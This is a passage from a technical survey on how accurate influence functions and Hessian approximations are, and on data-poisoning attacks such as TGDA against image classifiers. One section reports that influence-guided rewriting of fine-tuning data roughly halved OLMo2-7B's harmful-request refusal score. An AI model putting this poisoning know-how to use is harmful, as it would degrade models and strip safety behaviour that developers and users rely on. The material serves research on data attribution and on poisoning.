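Even if an attacker could compute inverse-Hessian products exactly, the resulting influence estimates would often fail to predict the effect of retraining. Basu and colleagues showed this with networks small enough for an exact calculation. They trained a network with one hidden layer on the Iris flower dataset, estimated how removing single training points would change the loss on a test flower, and then retrained without each point to find the true change. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true changes was 0.97 with weight decay (a training penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. A rank correlation of 1 means that the estimates put the points in exactly the right order, and 0 means that the order is no better than chance. The Hessian of the network without weight decay had no inverse, so even the "exact"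 calculation needed damping.

### Which assumptions fail

Learners usually stop training before they reach a minimum, and finishing the training can move the parameters more than changing the data does. In the earlier one-parameter model, with clean points (1, 1) and (2, 2) and a poisoned point (1, 0), suppose that training stops at w = 0.5 instead of at the minimum, 0.833. If the learner then drops the poisoned point and trains to the end, w rises by 0.5, to 1. Two thirds of that rise comes from finishing the original training, which would have taken w to 0.833 anyway, and removing the point accounts for the other 0.167. The influence formula, evaluated at w = 0.5, predicts a rise of 0.083.

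The same problem appeared when Basu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They removed one image at a time and trained for two more epochs, and the correlation between estimated and measured changes was below 0.15 for both test images. When they trained for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Removing a single image among 1.2 million is unlikely to have an effect that large, so the measured changes came mostly from the extra training.

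Negative curvature can reverse the sign of the estimate. If the loss curves downwards along some direction with eigenvalue −0.1, and the attacker adds a slight upward slope c, the formula predicts a shift of +10c. This is how far the maximum moves, but gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Damping of 0.11 raises the eigenvalue to 0.01 and changes the predicted shift to −100c. The sign is then correct, but the size depends heavily on the choice of damping. Near-zero eigenvalues also make the estimate unstable. For example, an error of 0.0005 in a curvature of 0.001 can double the predicted shift. Even so, Koh and Liang got good estimates from a small network whose Hessian had negative eigenvalues.

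Influence functions can work when the loss has many minima, and *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) calls it a misconception that they work only for convex losses. Each isolated minimum has its own derivative, but a learner who retrains from scratch may end up at a different minimum. In large networks the minima are also often not isolated, and then the response to a change in the data is undefined until we specify the training procedure.

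Two training runs can diverge even if they start from the same weights and their data differ only slightly. After one step the parameters differ slightly, which adds to the difference in the next gradients, and the gap can compound. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) proves an upper bound on this divergence and finds in experiments that influence predictions become less accurate as retraining continues.

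Randomness in training also makes influence estimates less reliable. *f-INE* (2025) shows that the loss on a given test point varies significantly between runs, and that influence scores change even when only the order of the training data changes. An attacker rarely knows the victim's random seed, so a score computed from one trained model may poorly predict a point's influence on the model the victim will train.

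### Depth, width and weight decay

Basu and colleagues varied the width and depth of networks trained on Iris, using the exact Hessian throughout. Widening a network of constant depth from 8 to 50 units lowered the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Deeper networks also gave worse estimates, with a considerable drop at eight layers. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth, and the predicted parameter changes matched the real ones poorly beyond five layers. In one of the deeper networks, raising weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 reduced the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

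They then tested larger networks, using approximate products. For each network they picked the test image with the highest loss, took the 40 training images with the most influence on it, and continued training without each one. The rank correlations were:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
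| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The small network has 2,600 parameters and LeNet has 44,000. On MNIST, the correlation falls steadily as networks get larger. On CIFAR-10, the pattern is less consistent, and for two networks the correlation is higher without weight decay. The table is noisy because each entry depends on a single test image. For the small network, the correlation ranges from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, and the estimates are poor for training images with below-average influence.

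An availability attacker cares about many validation points at once, so a test that pools several of them is more relevant. The small network's rank correlation was 0.78 with eight test images. A similar test of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, gave 0.11.

### The reply

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network shape, with and without weight decay. They found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the correlation, and they attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. They did confirm that the largest eigenvalue rises with both depth and width, but doubt that this harms the estimates.

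The repetition is an improvement, but the two experiments differ. Epifano and colleagues computed influence for only the last layer, and retrained only that layer after removing a point. With the earlier layers fixed, training the last layer of a standard classifier is a convex problem, so depth is much less likely to cause errors. Their result therefore casts doubt on the trends measured on Iris, but it doesn't show that influence estimates remain accurate in deep networks when all the layers are retrained.

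The two groups agree about larger networks. Epifano and colleagues found a significant correlation only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and it fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. They blame the way researchers check the estimates, which they say has three problems. First, rank correlation ignores size. It was about 0.85 in two of their examples, but the estimates matched the true changes up to a constant scale in one and were far off in the other. Second, retraining may move the model away from the original minimum. The test loss changed smoothly during retraining on Iris but erratically on MNIST. Third, one image in a training set of 60,000 has so little weight that its true effect may be too small to measure.

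The complaint about rank correlation counts against influence functions as much as it helps them, because estimates can have a high rank correlation and still be badly wrong in magnitude. The complaint about retraining matters a lot if the goal is to explain an existing model. It is a weaker defence of influence functions when they are used for an attack, because the victim will train a network on the poisoned data and the attack's success depends on the result.

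### What influence functions estimate instead

Bae and colleagues found where the disagreement comes from by starting with retraining from scratch and changing one thing at a time until they arrived at the influence estimate. The table gives the size of each step for ResNet-20 on a tenth of MNIST, measured as the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data.

| Step | Change | Size |
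|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Continue from the trained model instead of starting from scratch | 4.433 |
| Proximity gap | Penalise moving away from the trained parameters, as damping does | 4.061 |
| Non-convergence gap | Treat the model's current predictions as already optimal | 4.940 |
| Linearisation error | Replace the true response with its tangent line | 0.001 |
| Solver error | Compute the inverse-Hessian product with LiSSA | 0.002 |

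The last row shows that unlimited Hessian-vector products would have helped little here. A perfect solver would have removed an error of 0.002 and left three gaps each more than 2,000 times as large. The solver error was relatively larger for a small language model, at 3.3 compared with 61.7 for the largest gap. For logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, all five errors were zero to three decimal places. The solver can matter more on other tests, as Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found when they predicted the results of retraining on random halves of the data.

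After the first three changes, the target is no longer retraining but what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. Let wₛ be the parameters at which training stopped. If a training point z receives extra weight ε, the function returns the w that minimises

(1/n) · [D₁(w) + … + Dₙ(w)] + ε ℓ(z, w) + ½γ‖w − wₛ‖².

Here Dᵢ(w) is the Bregman divergence between the network's new output on training point i and its output at wₛ. It equals the loss at the new output, minus the loss at the old output, minus the change predicted by the loss's slope at the old output. For a squared loss ½(output − label)², it is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs, which does not depend on the label. The last term is the damping penalty. At ε = 0 the minimum is wₛ itself, even if training never finished.

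In the one-parameter example with training stopped at 0.5, removing the poisoned point means minimising 3(w − 0.5)² − ½w², ignoring damping. This gives w = 0.6, a rise of 0.1. The influence formula predicted a rise of 0.083, which is close to 0.1 but far from the 0.5 that the learner gets by training to the end.

The same thing happens in networks. Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training points, one at a time, and correlated the estimated changes in test loss with the measured ones. These are ordinary (Pearson) correlations, which test for a straight-line relation:

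| Network on MNIST | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 points, the differences between the first two columns mean little, but the last column is clearly different. Retraining from scratch reused the original starting weights and, for most of the run, the original batch order, so a different random seed does not explain the poor match. Basu and colleagues had reported in a smaller check that retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained model gave similar results, but the large warm-start gaps suggest that this does not hold in general.

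Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are accurate rather than fragile, but that they estimate the proximal Bregman response instead of the effect of retraining from scratch. This response describes a model that starts from its existing weights and is penalised for changing its predictions or moving far from those weights. The estimate is still useful for some tasks, such as finding wrong labels. In a tenth of MNIST with 10% of the labels randomised, checking the 20% of images with the highest scores from the proximal Bregman response would find more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions did about as well. The estimate does not suit an attacker, because the victim starts from random weights and has no old predictions to keep.

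One of their additional tests is closer to what the attacker needs. They continued training twice, once with the point and once without it, and took the difference between the two results, which largely cancelled the effect of longer training. On four datasets, this difference had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.92 with influence estimates. The correlation was 0.05 to 0.44 when they compared only the run without the point with the original model. So influence functions capture a good part of the effect of changing the data, as long as both runs start from the same trained model. An attacker who keeps updating a stand-in model from its previous state is in roughly this situation during the attack. The prediction is most likely to fail when the victim trains from scratch.

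### When the solutions form a curve

Wang, Wang and Ban (2025), in *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, drop the requirement that the Hessian be invertible. They study how the whole set of solutions moves when the training data change, rather than following one minimum.

Their example is the earlier two-weight network, now with weights w₁ and w₂ and training points (1, 2) and (2, 4). Every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 2 fits perfectly, and training happens to end at (1, 2). An attacker then changes the inputs to 0.8 and 1.6 but leaves the labels alone, and the perfect pairs become those with w₁w₂ = 2.5. The Hessian again has no inverse, but the equation behind the formula,

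Hv + BΔx = 0,

where Δx is the change in the data and v the change in the weights, still has solutions. Here it reduces to 2v₁ + v₂ = 0.4, which is a whole line of possible shifts. The shortest takes the weights to (1.16, 2.08) and lowers the loss on the altered data from 0.4 to about 0.012. A pseudo-inverse, the usual substitute for a missing inverse, finds only this one shift. When the Hessian does have an inverse, the line shrinks to a single point and the method gives the ordinary influence function.

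Wang, Wang and Ban also prove a stability result for fully connected networks. If the data move by a small distance δ, every nearby solution for the new data lies within κδ of some solution for the old data, where κ is a constant that depends on the network and the data and can be large. The theorem does not require an invertible Hessian, but it requires the columns of H and B together to span all p parameter directions. The two-weight example fails this condition because H and B both point only along (2, 1), although the estimates there were still good.

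They applied the method to ResNet-56 and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. After they perturbed ten images, the loss on those images was 0.0045 with the original weights and 0.00006 with the estimated new weights. When they perturbed 500 images, different random seeds gave different estimates, and each moved the weights into the valley of the new loss.

This shows that the method can find parameters that fit the altered data, which is easier than predicting which parameters retraining will reach. Solutions with equal training loss can differ in validation loss, as in the earlier example of ties, and the attacker needs to know which one the victim will reach. With a set of candidates, an attacker could at least see this uncertainty and check whether the poison does damage across the whole set, much as the pessimistic attacker does in the bilevel formulation. The experiments did not measure validation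 loss, however.

### Many points at once

Most of this evidence comes from removing one point, while a poisoner adds hundreds or thousands. Basu and colleagues suggest measuring groups because their larger effects are easier to distinguish from noise. But a larger change also makes the linear approximation less accurate. On Iris, their estimates were accurate for small groups and poor for large ones. For ResNet-18, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, depending on group size. Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error, which was negligible for single points, rose sharply as they removed more of the training set, and that the warm-start gap also grew.

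Adding up individual influences also ignores how points work together. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for part of this. Let u be the sum of H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, w*) over the m points in a group. Adding the group to n training points shifts the parameters by about −u/n, and a second-order expansion of the validation loss predicts a change of

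−(1/n) g·u + (1/2n²) u·H_V u,

where H_V is the Hessian of the validation loss. The first term is the usual sum of influences. The second contains a contribution from every pair of points, which is positive if the two push the model in similar directions and negative if they push in opposite ones.

If a learner returns the average of its data, and the clean and validation averages are both 0, then the validation gradient g is 0 and ordinary influence predicts that a small amount of poison does no harm. Adding 3% more points at 10 gives −u/n = 0.3, so the second term predicts that the loss will rise by 0.045, close to the true rise of 0.042. If half the added points are at 10 and half at −10, they cancel, and the formula correctly predicts no change.

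Heo and colleagues tested the correction on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a nine-layer ResNet. They chose groups of similar examples, because these are hard for additive estimates, and retrained from scratch without each group. The correction improved the rank correlation in every case, by as much as 0.67, and made it clearly positive even where the ordinary estimate's correlation was close to zero. Adding a second-order term to the predicted parameter shift, a different correction, gave unstable results. That the simpler correction worked suggests that part of the error in group estimates comes from the curvature of the validation loss, not only from the curvature of the training loss.

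For poison, the interaction term adds to the harm, so similar points can do more damage together than their separate scores suggest. This fits the earlier result that copies of just two points are enough to attack a linear model. For useful training data, the same term reduces the benefit, because a near-duplicate helps less than the first example. Heo and colleagues saw this when they chose data for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Picking the examples with the best individual influence scores did worse than random selection on six of seven tasks, while using the correction beat random selection on all seven.

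### Large changes to each point

Attackers also change the content of training points, often drastically, and influence scores are a poor guide to how much effect this will have. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* reports experiments aimed at changing how often four language models decline to answer unanswerable questions. The researchers used influence scores to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for each model, then deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses. Influence scores are meant to predict the effects of deleting and doubling, but these effects were weak, inconsistent and sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the weights by other amounts did not help. Rewriting the responses had strong effects in the intended direction.

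A second experiment concerned refusals of harmful requests by OLMo2-7B, with HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, as one of the tests. The model's score was 0.841 before any changes, and higher is safer:

| Change to the fine-tuning data | HarmBench score |
|---|---|
| Delete the examples with scores that favour refusal | 0.825 |
| Double the weight of examples with scores that oppose refusal | 0.863 |
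| Rewrite random examples to oppose refusal | 0.631 |
| Rewrite the examples with scores that favour refusal so that they oppose it | 0.416 |

Doubling the weight of the examples that supposedly opposed refusal should have lowered the score, but it raised the score slightly. Rewriting random examples lowered it by 0.21, and rewriting the selected ones lowered it by about twice as much. Influence scores therefore helped to choose which examples to rewrite but did not predict the effect of reweighting them. On another test of harmful requests, however, random rewriting did almost as much damage as influence-guided rewriting. Both experiments target a particular behaviour, not overall accuracy.

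A rewritten response has a different gradient from the original, so the influence of the original doesn't predict the effect of replacing it. Koh and Liang's formula for replacing a point accounts for this difference, but an attacker is still better off making small changes than relying on one prediction for a large change. An imperfect gradient can still point towards more damage, and retraining after each small change shows whether the damage increased.

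## Cheaper approximations of the Hessian

An attacker who retrains after every small change to the poison needs a new inverse-Hessian product each time. Conjugate gradient and LiSSA take hundreds or thousands of steps to compute each product. Replacing the Hessian with a matrix simple enough to invert directly avoids these steps. Martens and Grosse (2015) proposed one such matrix, K-FAC, in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* to speed up ordinary training, and researchers later applied it to influence functions. K-FAC simplifies the Hessian in three ways, each of which discards some of the curvature.

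### From the Hessian to two small matrices

The Gauss-Newton matrix G is one part of the Hessian. For training example i, let Jᵢ be the table of slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and let Cᵢ be the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. Then

H = G + R, where G = (1/n) · [J₁ᵀC₁J₁ + … + JₙᵀCₙJₙ].

The remainder R contains the curvature of each output, weighted by the slope of the loss with respect to that output. If the network fits every training example almost perfectly, those slopes are close to zero and dropping R changes little. Otherwise R can contribute negative curvature, which G leaves out. In the two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the Hessian at (½, ½) has eigenvalues 0.75 and −0.25, while G has 0.5 and 0. At the minimum (1, 1) the two matrices are identical.

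G is the correct matrix, not a substitute for the Hessian, for computing the derivative of the proximal Bregman response, which Bae and colleagues identified as what influence functions estimate in practice. That derivative is −(G + γI)⁻¹∇ℓ(z, w), where γ is the damping.

G still has a row and a column for every parameter. The next simplification zeroes every entry that links two layers, which leaves one block per layer, and each block can be inverted separately. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) explains that the discarded entries measure how similarly two layers change the network's outputs.

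Dropping the entries of G that link different layers can remove flat directions. At (1, 1) in the two-weight network, all four entries of G are 1, so the curvature is 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). Keeping only the diagonal makes the curvature 1 in every direction. With damping of 0.1, a slope of c along the flat direction moves the estimated minimum by 10c using the full G, but by only 0.91c using the diagonal. Many flat directions in real networks also come from rescaling one layer against the next, so an attacker who uses a separate block for each layer may badly underestimate how far the poison can move the model along them.

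A single block can still be enormous. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has 10¹² entries and fills 4 terabytes. K-FAC shrinks it by using the way backpropagation computes gradients. For one training example, let a be the layer's inputs and s the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight from input j to output i is then sᵢaⱼ. With the usual classification loss, each entry of the block is the average product of two such gradients,

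average of (sᵢsₖ · aⱼaₗ),

where the labels come from random draws from the model's own predictions, not from the training set. K-FAC replaces this with

(average of sᵢsₖ) · (average of aⱼaₗ),

or, for the whole block,

block ≈ A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of ssᵀ.

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S. A and S have a million entries each, so the approximation requires storing 2 × 10⁶ numbers (8 megabytes) instead of 10¹².

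The inverse is just as compact. If V is the layer's part of the validation gradient, with a row for each output and a column for each input, the layer's part of the inverse product is S⁻¹VA⁻¹. Inverting the two factors takes about 2 × 10⁹ operations, compared with 10¹⁸ for the full block. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, inverting the factors takes about 20 microseconds, while inverting the full block takes nearly three hours.

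However, K-FAC leaves out any relationship between a layer's inputs and its slopes. Suppose one weight's input is 1 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest, and the slope is 1 or −1 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest. K-FAC gives this weight a curvature of ½ × ½ = ¼. The true curvature is ½ if the slope is nonzero exactly when the input is 1, and 0 if the slope is nonzero only when the input is 0.

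### Correcting the eigenvalues

George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, proposed a partial repair called EK-FAC. The eigenvectors of A ⊗ S are the Kronecker products of the eigenvectors of A and S, and its eigenvalues are products of theirs. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors, collected in a matrix Q, but replaces each eigenvalue with the average squared gradient along its eigenvector:

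block ≈ QΛQᵀ, where Λₖₖ = average of [(Qᵀ∇ℓ)ₖ]².

In the one-weight example, this gives the correct curvature in both cases. For the 1,000 × 1,000 layer, EK-FAC stores two sets of eigenvectors and a million eigenvalues, or 3 million numbers in all. Damping just adds γ to each eigenvalue.

George and colleagues proved that, given these eigenvectors, EK-FAC's eigenvalues minimize the total squared error between the approximation and the true block. EK-FAC is therefore never further from the block than K-FAC by this measure. But they warn that a closer matrix does not guarantee a closer inverse product. If the true curvatures are 100 and 0.01, estimating the first as 101 is an error of 1 and barely changes the inverse, while estimating the second as 0.1 is an error of only 0.09 but shrinks the corresponding entry of the inverse from 100 to 10.

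The eigenvectors can be wrong too. Zhu and Cangelosi derive an error bound for EK-FAC that depends only on its eigenvalues, and conclude that it is much more accurate than LiSSA for large models. Their derivation treats the true matrix and the approximation as having the same eigenvectors. Hong and colleagues compared the two sets of eigenvectors and found that they matched less well in deeper networks.

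Fitting K-FAC takes a pass over the training data, and EK-FAC takes another for the eigenvalues. An auditor can reuse the fit for every question, but an attacker has to refit as the model changes. George and colleagues suggest a compromise for ordinary training that might also suit an attacker: update the eigenvalues, which takes little computation, after every batch and recompute the eigenvectors only occasionally. (At least one poisoning attack uses K-FAC.)

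### Influence functions on language models

EK-FAC made influence functions practical for large language models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied it to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For a given prompt and response, they searched for the training passages that most raised the response's probability. Like the later evaluations of curvature, this work ranks or traces existing training data and does not optimise new data.

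They fitted EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters, and treated the rest of the model as fixed. These layers apply the same weights to every token, so the gradient for a passage is a sum of products, one per token. They estimated A and S as if the tokens were independent, then used the full sums to correct the eigenvalues.

Retraining such models to check the estimates would have taken far too much compute, so the group compared the estimates with the proximal Bregman response instead, using small networks and the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, and both did better than a plain product of gradients with no curvature. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster for several queries, because LiSSA has to start again for each one.

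Most of the remaining computation was for the training gradients. Computing them for the entire training corpus would take as much work as the original training, and a naive search would repeat this for every question. One remedy was to keep only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question, but this misses passages related by meaning alone. The other was to compress many questions to fit in memory together, so that a single pass over at least 10 million passages could cover them all.

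The influence was spread over many passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. A score of 1 means adding one copy of a passage would multiply the response's probability by about 2.7, and scores above 0.1 were rare. These results don't limit what a poisoner could do, since nobody had written the passages to have a large effect.

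EK-FAC has since become a common choice. *Bergson* (2026), which introduces a software library for tracing training data, notes that an earlier package, Kronfluence, can run K-FAC and EK-FAC on models up to LLaMA-3-8B. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used Kronfluence to select the examples it rewrote, again fitting only MLP layers. In a demonstration on a 410-million-parameter model, *dattri-LLM* (2026) also covers attention layers, but it fits the curvature on only 32 paragraphs.

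*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, shows why researchers avoid the raw Hessian. Conjugate gradient repeatedly hit negative curvature and stopped early, and the influence estimates depended strongly on whether the limit was 10, 40 or 160 iterations, so the study used EK-FAC instead.

### Which simplification costs the most

To find out how much each simplification matters, Hong and colleagues used networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained them on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. They evaluated the influence estimates with the linear datamodelling score, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results of retraining on random halves of the data. Computing this score took about 5,000 training runs for each setting.

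More accurate curvature approximations gave better predictions. The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix generally did best, followed by a block-diagonal approximation, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The table breaks down the gap between the Hessian and K-FAC for a network with eight hidden layers. Curvature error here means how much a vector changes when it is multiplied by the approximate inverse and then by the Hessian.

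| Step | Curvature error, 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs | Lost prediction score, 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 3% | 0% | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to separate blocks | 7% | 13% | 8% | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Separate blocks to EK-FAC | 30% | 27% | 51% | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 58% | 41% | 18% | 24% | 39% |

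Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues cause most of the curvature error and most of the loss in prediction. Their results mostly support the first claim but not the second. Across eight combinations of training length, depth and width, the eigenvalues caused the largest share of the lost score in only two, and never more than 46% of it.

The most damaging step depends on the stage of training. After 10 epochs the network still makes large errors, so R is large and dropping it accounts for nearly three quarters of the loss. After 1,000 epochs dropping R hardly matters, and ignoring the links between layers does the most harm. The total loss is smaller late in training, however, because the five matrices gave more similar predictions by then. The experiments used no damping and discarded eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001, so these shares might differ under the damping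 that most applications use.

### Using EK-FAC inside an iterative solver

K-FAC and EK-FAC share a weakness that LiSSA doesn't have: once fitted, they offer no simple way to trade more computation for a more accurate answer. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues combined the two approaches in an algorithm called ASTRA. It repeats LiSSA's update but multiplies each step by the damped inverse of the EK-FAC matrix K:

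v ← v − η(K + γI)⁻¹[(G + γI)v − g].

If the iteration starts from v = 0 with a step size of 1, its first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer. Further steps correct that answer using products with G itself, which gradually removes the errors from separating the layers and factoring the blocks, but the Gauss-Newton simplification and the damping remain.

This works because K only has to be roughly right. Suppose the curvatures are 100 and 0.01, for which the plain recursion needed about 46,000 steps. If K's estimate is twice the true curvature in the flat direction and half the true curvature in the steep one, a step size of 0.5 removes the error in the steep direction in one step and a quarter of the remaining error in the flat direction at each step. About 16 steps then reduce the error in the flat direction to 1%. Real networks need more steps because the solver estimates G from random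 batches, but a few hundred were enough in the experiments.

Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on small regression tasks, image classifiers and a fine-tuned GPT-2 language model. They used the same kind of score as Hong and colleagues, which required fine-tuning 1,000 models for GPT-2. ASTRA beat EK-FAC in almost every setting and scored around 0.5 in many of them. Averaging its estimates over models trained with different random seeds often raised the score to 0.6.

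The largest gain was on ResNet-9, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where ASTRA with averaging scored 0.6 and EK-FAC scored 0.25. Convolutional layers reuse the same weights across an image, so EK-FAC needs extra assumptions, including that slopes at different positions are uncorrelated. Most image networks in poisoning experiments are convolutional, so EK-FAC may also be inaccurate for attackers.

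These scores look much better than the correlations for removing single points, partly because the test is easier. Leaving out half the data has a large effect, and averaging the retrained models over several seeds removes much of the noise. An attacker who adds many points and cares about average damage is closer to this situation than to removing one point.

### Does better curvature help on language models?

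Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the questions that only the full model got right, which suggests the removed sentences had taught it the answer. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences came from the removed set.

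One study compared three treatments of curvature. GradSim uses none and compares gradients directly. TrackStar estimates a matrix from compressed gradients, using the actual training labels. The third is K-FAC, which the study also adapted to compressed gradients.

Correcting for curvature helped. GradSim, which makes no such correction, was the weakest throughout, while K-FAC was the best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar was the best on facts. For the grammatical patterns, the best method's share of relevant examples in its top ten ranged from 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars". For facts, it was 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. A standard keyword search found reflexives perfectly, so a simpler method can sometimes beat all three. Training used only one random seed.

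The eigenvalue correction made almost no difference. In a smaller comparison on the grammatical patterns, EK-FAC averaged 56.1% and K-FAC 55.9%, and the two ranked sentences almost identically. The group judged the gain too small to justify another pass over the data. They also cited work by Jaburi and colleagues on fine-tuned models, in which EK-FAC often did no better than using no curvature.

This seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues, who found that replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC clearly hurt predictions. The two results use different measures, which may explain part of the conflict. Relevant sentences reach the top ten as long as they score above the rest, so an approximation can get many scores wrong and still find them. Predicting the result of retraining on half of the digit images means adding up about 800 scores, including small ones, so errors in their relative size matter more.

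Damping may also matter because it reduces differences between small eigenvalues, where a correction would otherwise have the most effect on the inverse. The language-model comparison used damping, but the digit experiment did not. The models are also very different, and no study has changed these factors one at a time. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes the related criticism that researchers have largely developed attribution methods separately from the ways of evaluating them.

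Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as good as LiSSA, whereas Wang and colleagues improved on EK-FAC substantially. These results could also be consistent because the earlier comparison used the proximal Bregman response as its measure and the later one used retraining. LiSSA is a weak standard if it stops before the flat directions converge, so matching it does not show that EK-FAC's inverse is accurate.

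For an attacker, retraining scores are more informative than top-ten retrieval, but neither tests the hypergradient directly. To alter a poisoned image, the attacker needs to know how each pixel affects the validation loss, which depends on the direction of v as well as on how v ranks existing images. An approximation could rank a training set well and still get the sign of the gradient wrong for some pixels.

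## Attacks on neural networks with approximate second-order steps

The most direct way to test an approximate hypergradient is to build poison with it and train a network on the poisoned data. Lu and colleagues did this with total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), the attack that produced their results quoted in earlier sections.

### Taking turns with the learner

The attacker alternates between updating the poison and training a stand-in learner. It moves the poison a short way along the hypergradient −BᵀH⁻¹g, using conjugate gradient to solve Hv = g. It then trains the learner on the clean and poisoned data together with ordinary gradient steps, 20 by default, before updating the poison again.

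The learner never finishes training between the attacker's moves, so the attacker evaluates the formula at a point that isn't quite a minimum. In the earlier one-parameter model, with clean points (1, 1) and (2, 2) and a poisoned point (1, 0), the exact derivative with respect to the poisoned label is −1/36. Suppose the learner starts from the clean solution, w = 1, where g is zero and the attacker can't tell which way to move. One gradient step of size 0.1 takes w to 0.9, where the formula gives −1/60, which has the right sign but only 60% of the exact magnitude. After three steps the estimate reaches 94% of the exact value, and after 20 it is practically exact.

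The learner takes much longer to converge along a network's flat directions. Where the curvature is 0.001, 20 steps of size 0.1 cover only 0.2% of the distance to the minimum. But the learner keeps its weights between rounds, so it can catch up over the attack's 200 epochs. When Lu and colleagues restarted it from the clean weights at every update, the attack on a convolutional network trained on MNIST reduced accuracy by 0.80 points instead of 1.11.

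They also mention two related algorithms that use the inverse Hessian in the learner's moves. One corrects the learner's weights for the attacker's latest step, and the other replaces the learner's gradient steps with Newton steps, which divide the gradient by the curvature. TGDA did the most damage in preliminary tests.

### One generator for all the poison

Earlier attacks usually adjusted the pixels of one poisoned image at a time. TGDA trains a generator, a network that takes a clean image and its label and returns a poisoned image with the same label. The attacker optimises the generator's parameters θ. By the chain rule, the hypergradient for θ is the sum over all poisoned images of

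−(dxᵢ/dθ)ᵀ Bᵢᵀ v,

where xᵢ is the i-th poisoned image. One solution of Hv = g therefore updates all the poison together. A larger budget means feeding more images to the same generator, and Lu and colleagues report that the running time does not grow with it.

To disguise the poison, they first train the generator to reproduce its input, so that its output starts out looking like clean data. This also makes the attack stronger. Without this pretraining, the accuracy loss from the attack fell from 2.79 points to 0.26 for logistic regression and from 1.11 to 0.41 for the convolutional network. After the attack, they discard the stand-in model and train a new one from scratch on the clean and poisoned data, a test that influence estimates often fail.

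### Damage and running time

The table shows percentage points of accuracy lost at a budget of 3%, with hours of computation in brackets. Back-gradient and MetaPoison differentiate through some of the learner's training steps, and MetaPoison was designed for targeted attacks.

| Attack | MNIST, logistic regression | MNIST, three-layer network | MNIST, convolutional network | CIFAR-10, convolutional network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
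|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1.52 (0) | 0.05 (0) | 0.01 (0) | 0.45 (0) | 0.16 (0) |
| Min-max | 2.55 (0.7) | −0.03 (13) | −0.42 (63) | – | – |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 (19) | 0.22 (73) | 0.06 (246) | – | – |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27) | 0.37 (239) | 0.09 (2,153) | – | – |
| MetaPoison | – | – | – | 1.13 (35) | 2.05 (108) |
| TGDA | 2.79 (1.1) | 1.50 (15) | 1.11 (75) | 4.29 (42) | 5.54 (162) |

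(Subtracting the printed accuracies gives slightly different losses in a few cells, such as 0.11 instead of 0.09 for back-gradient on the convolutional network.)

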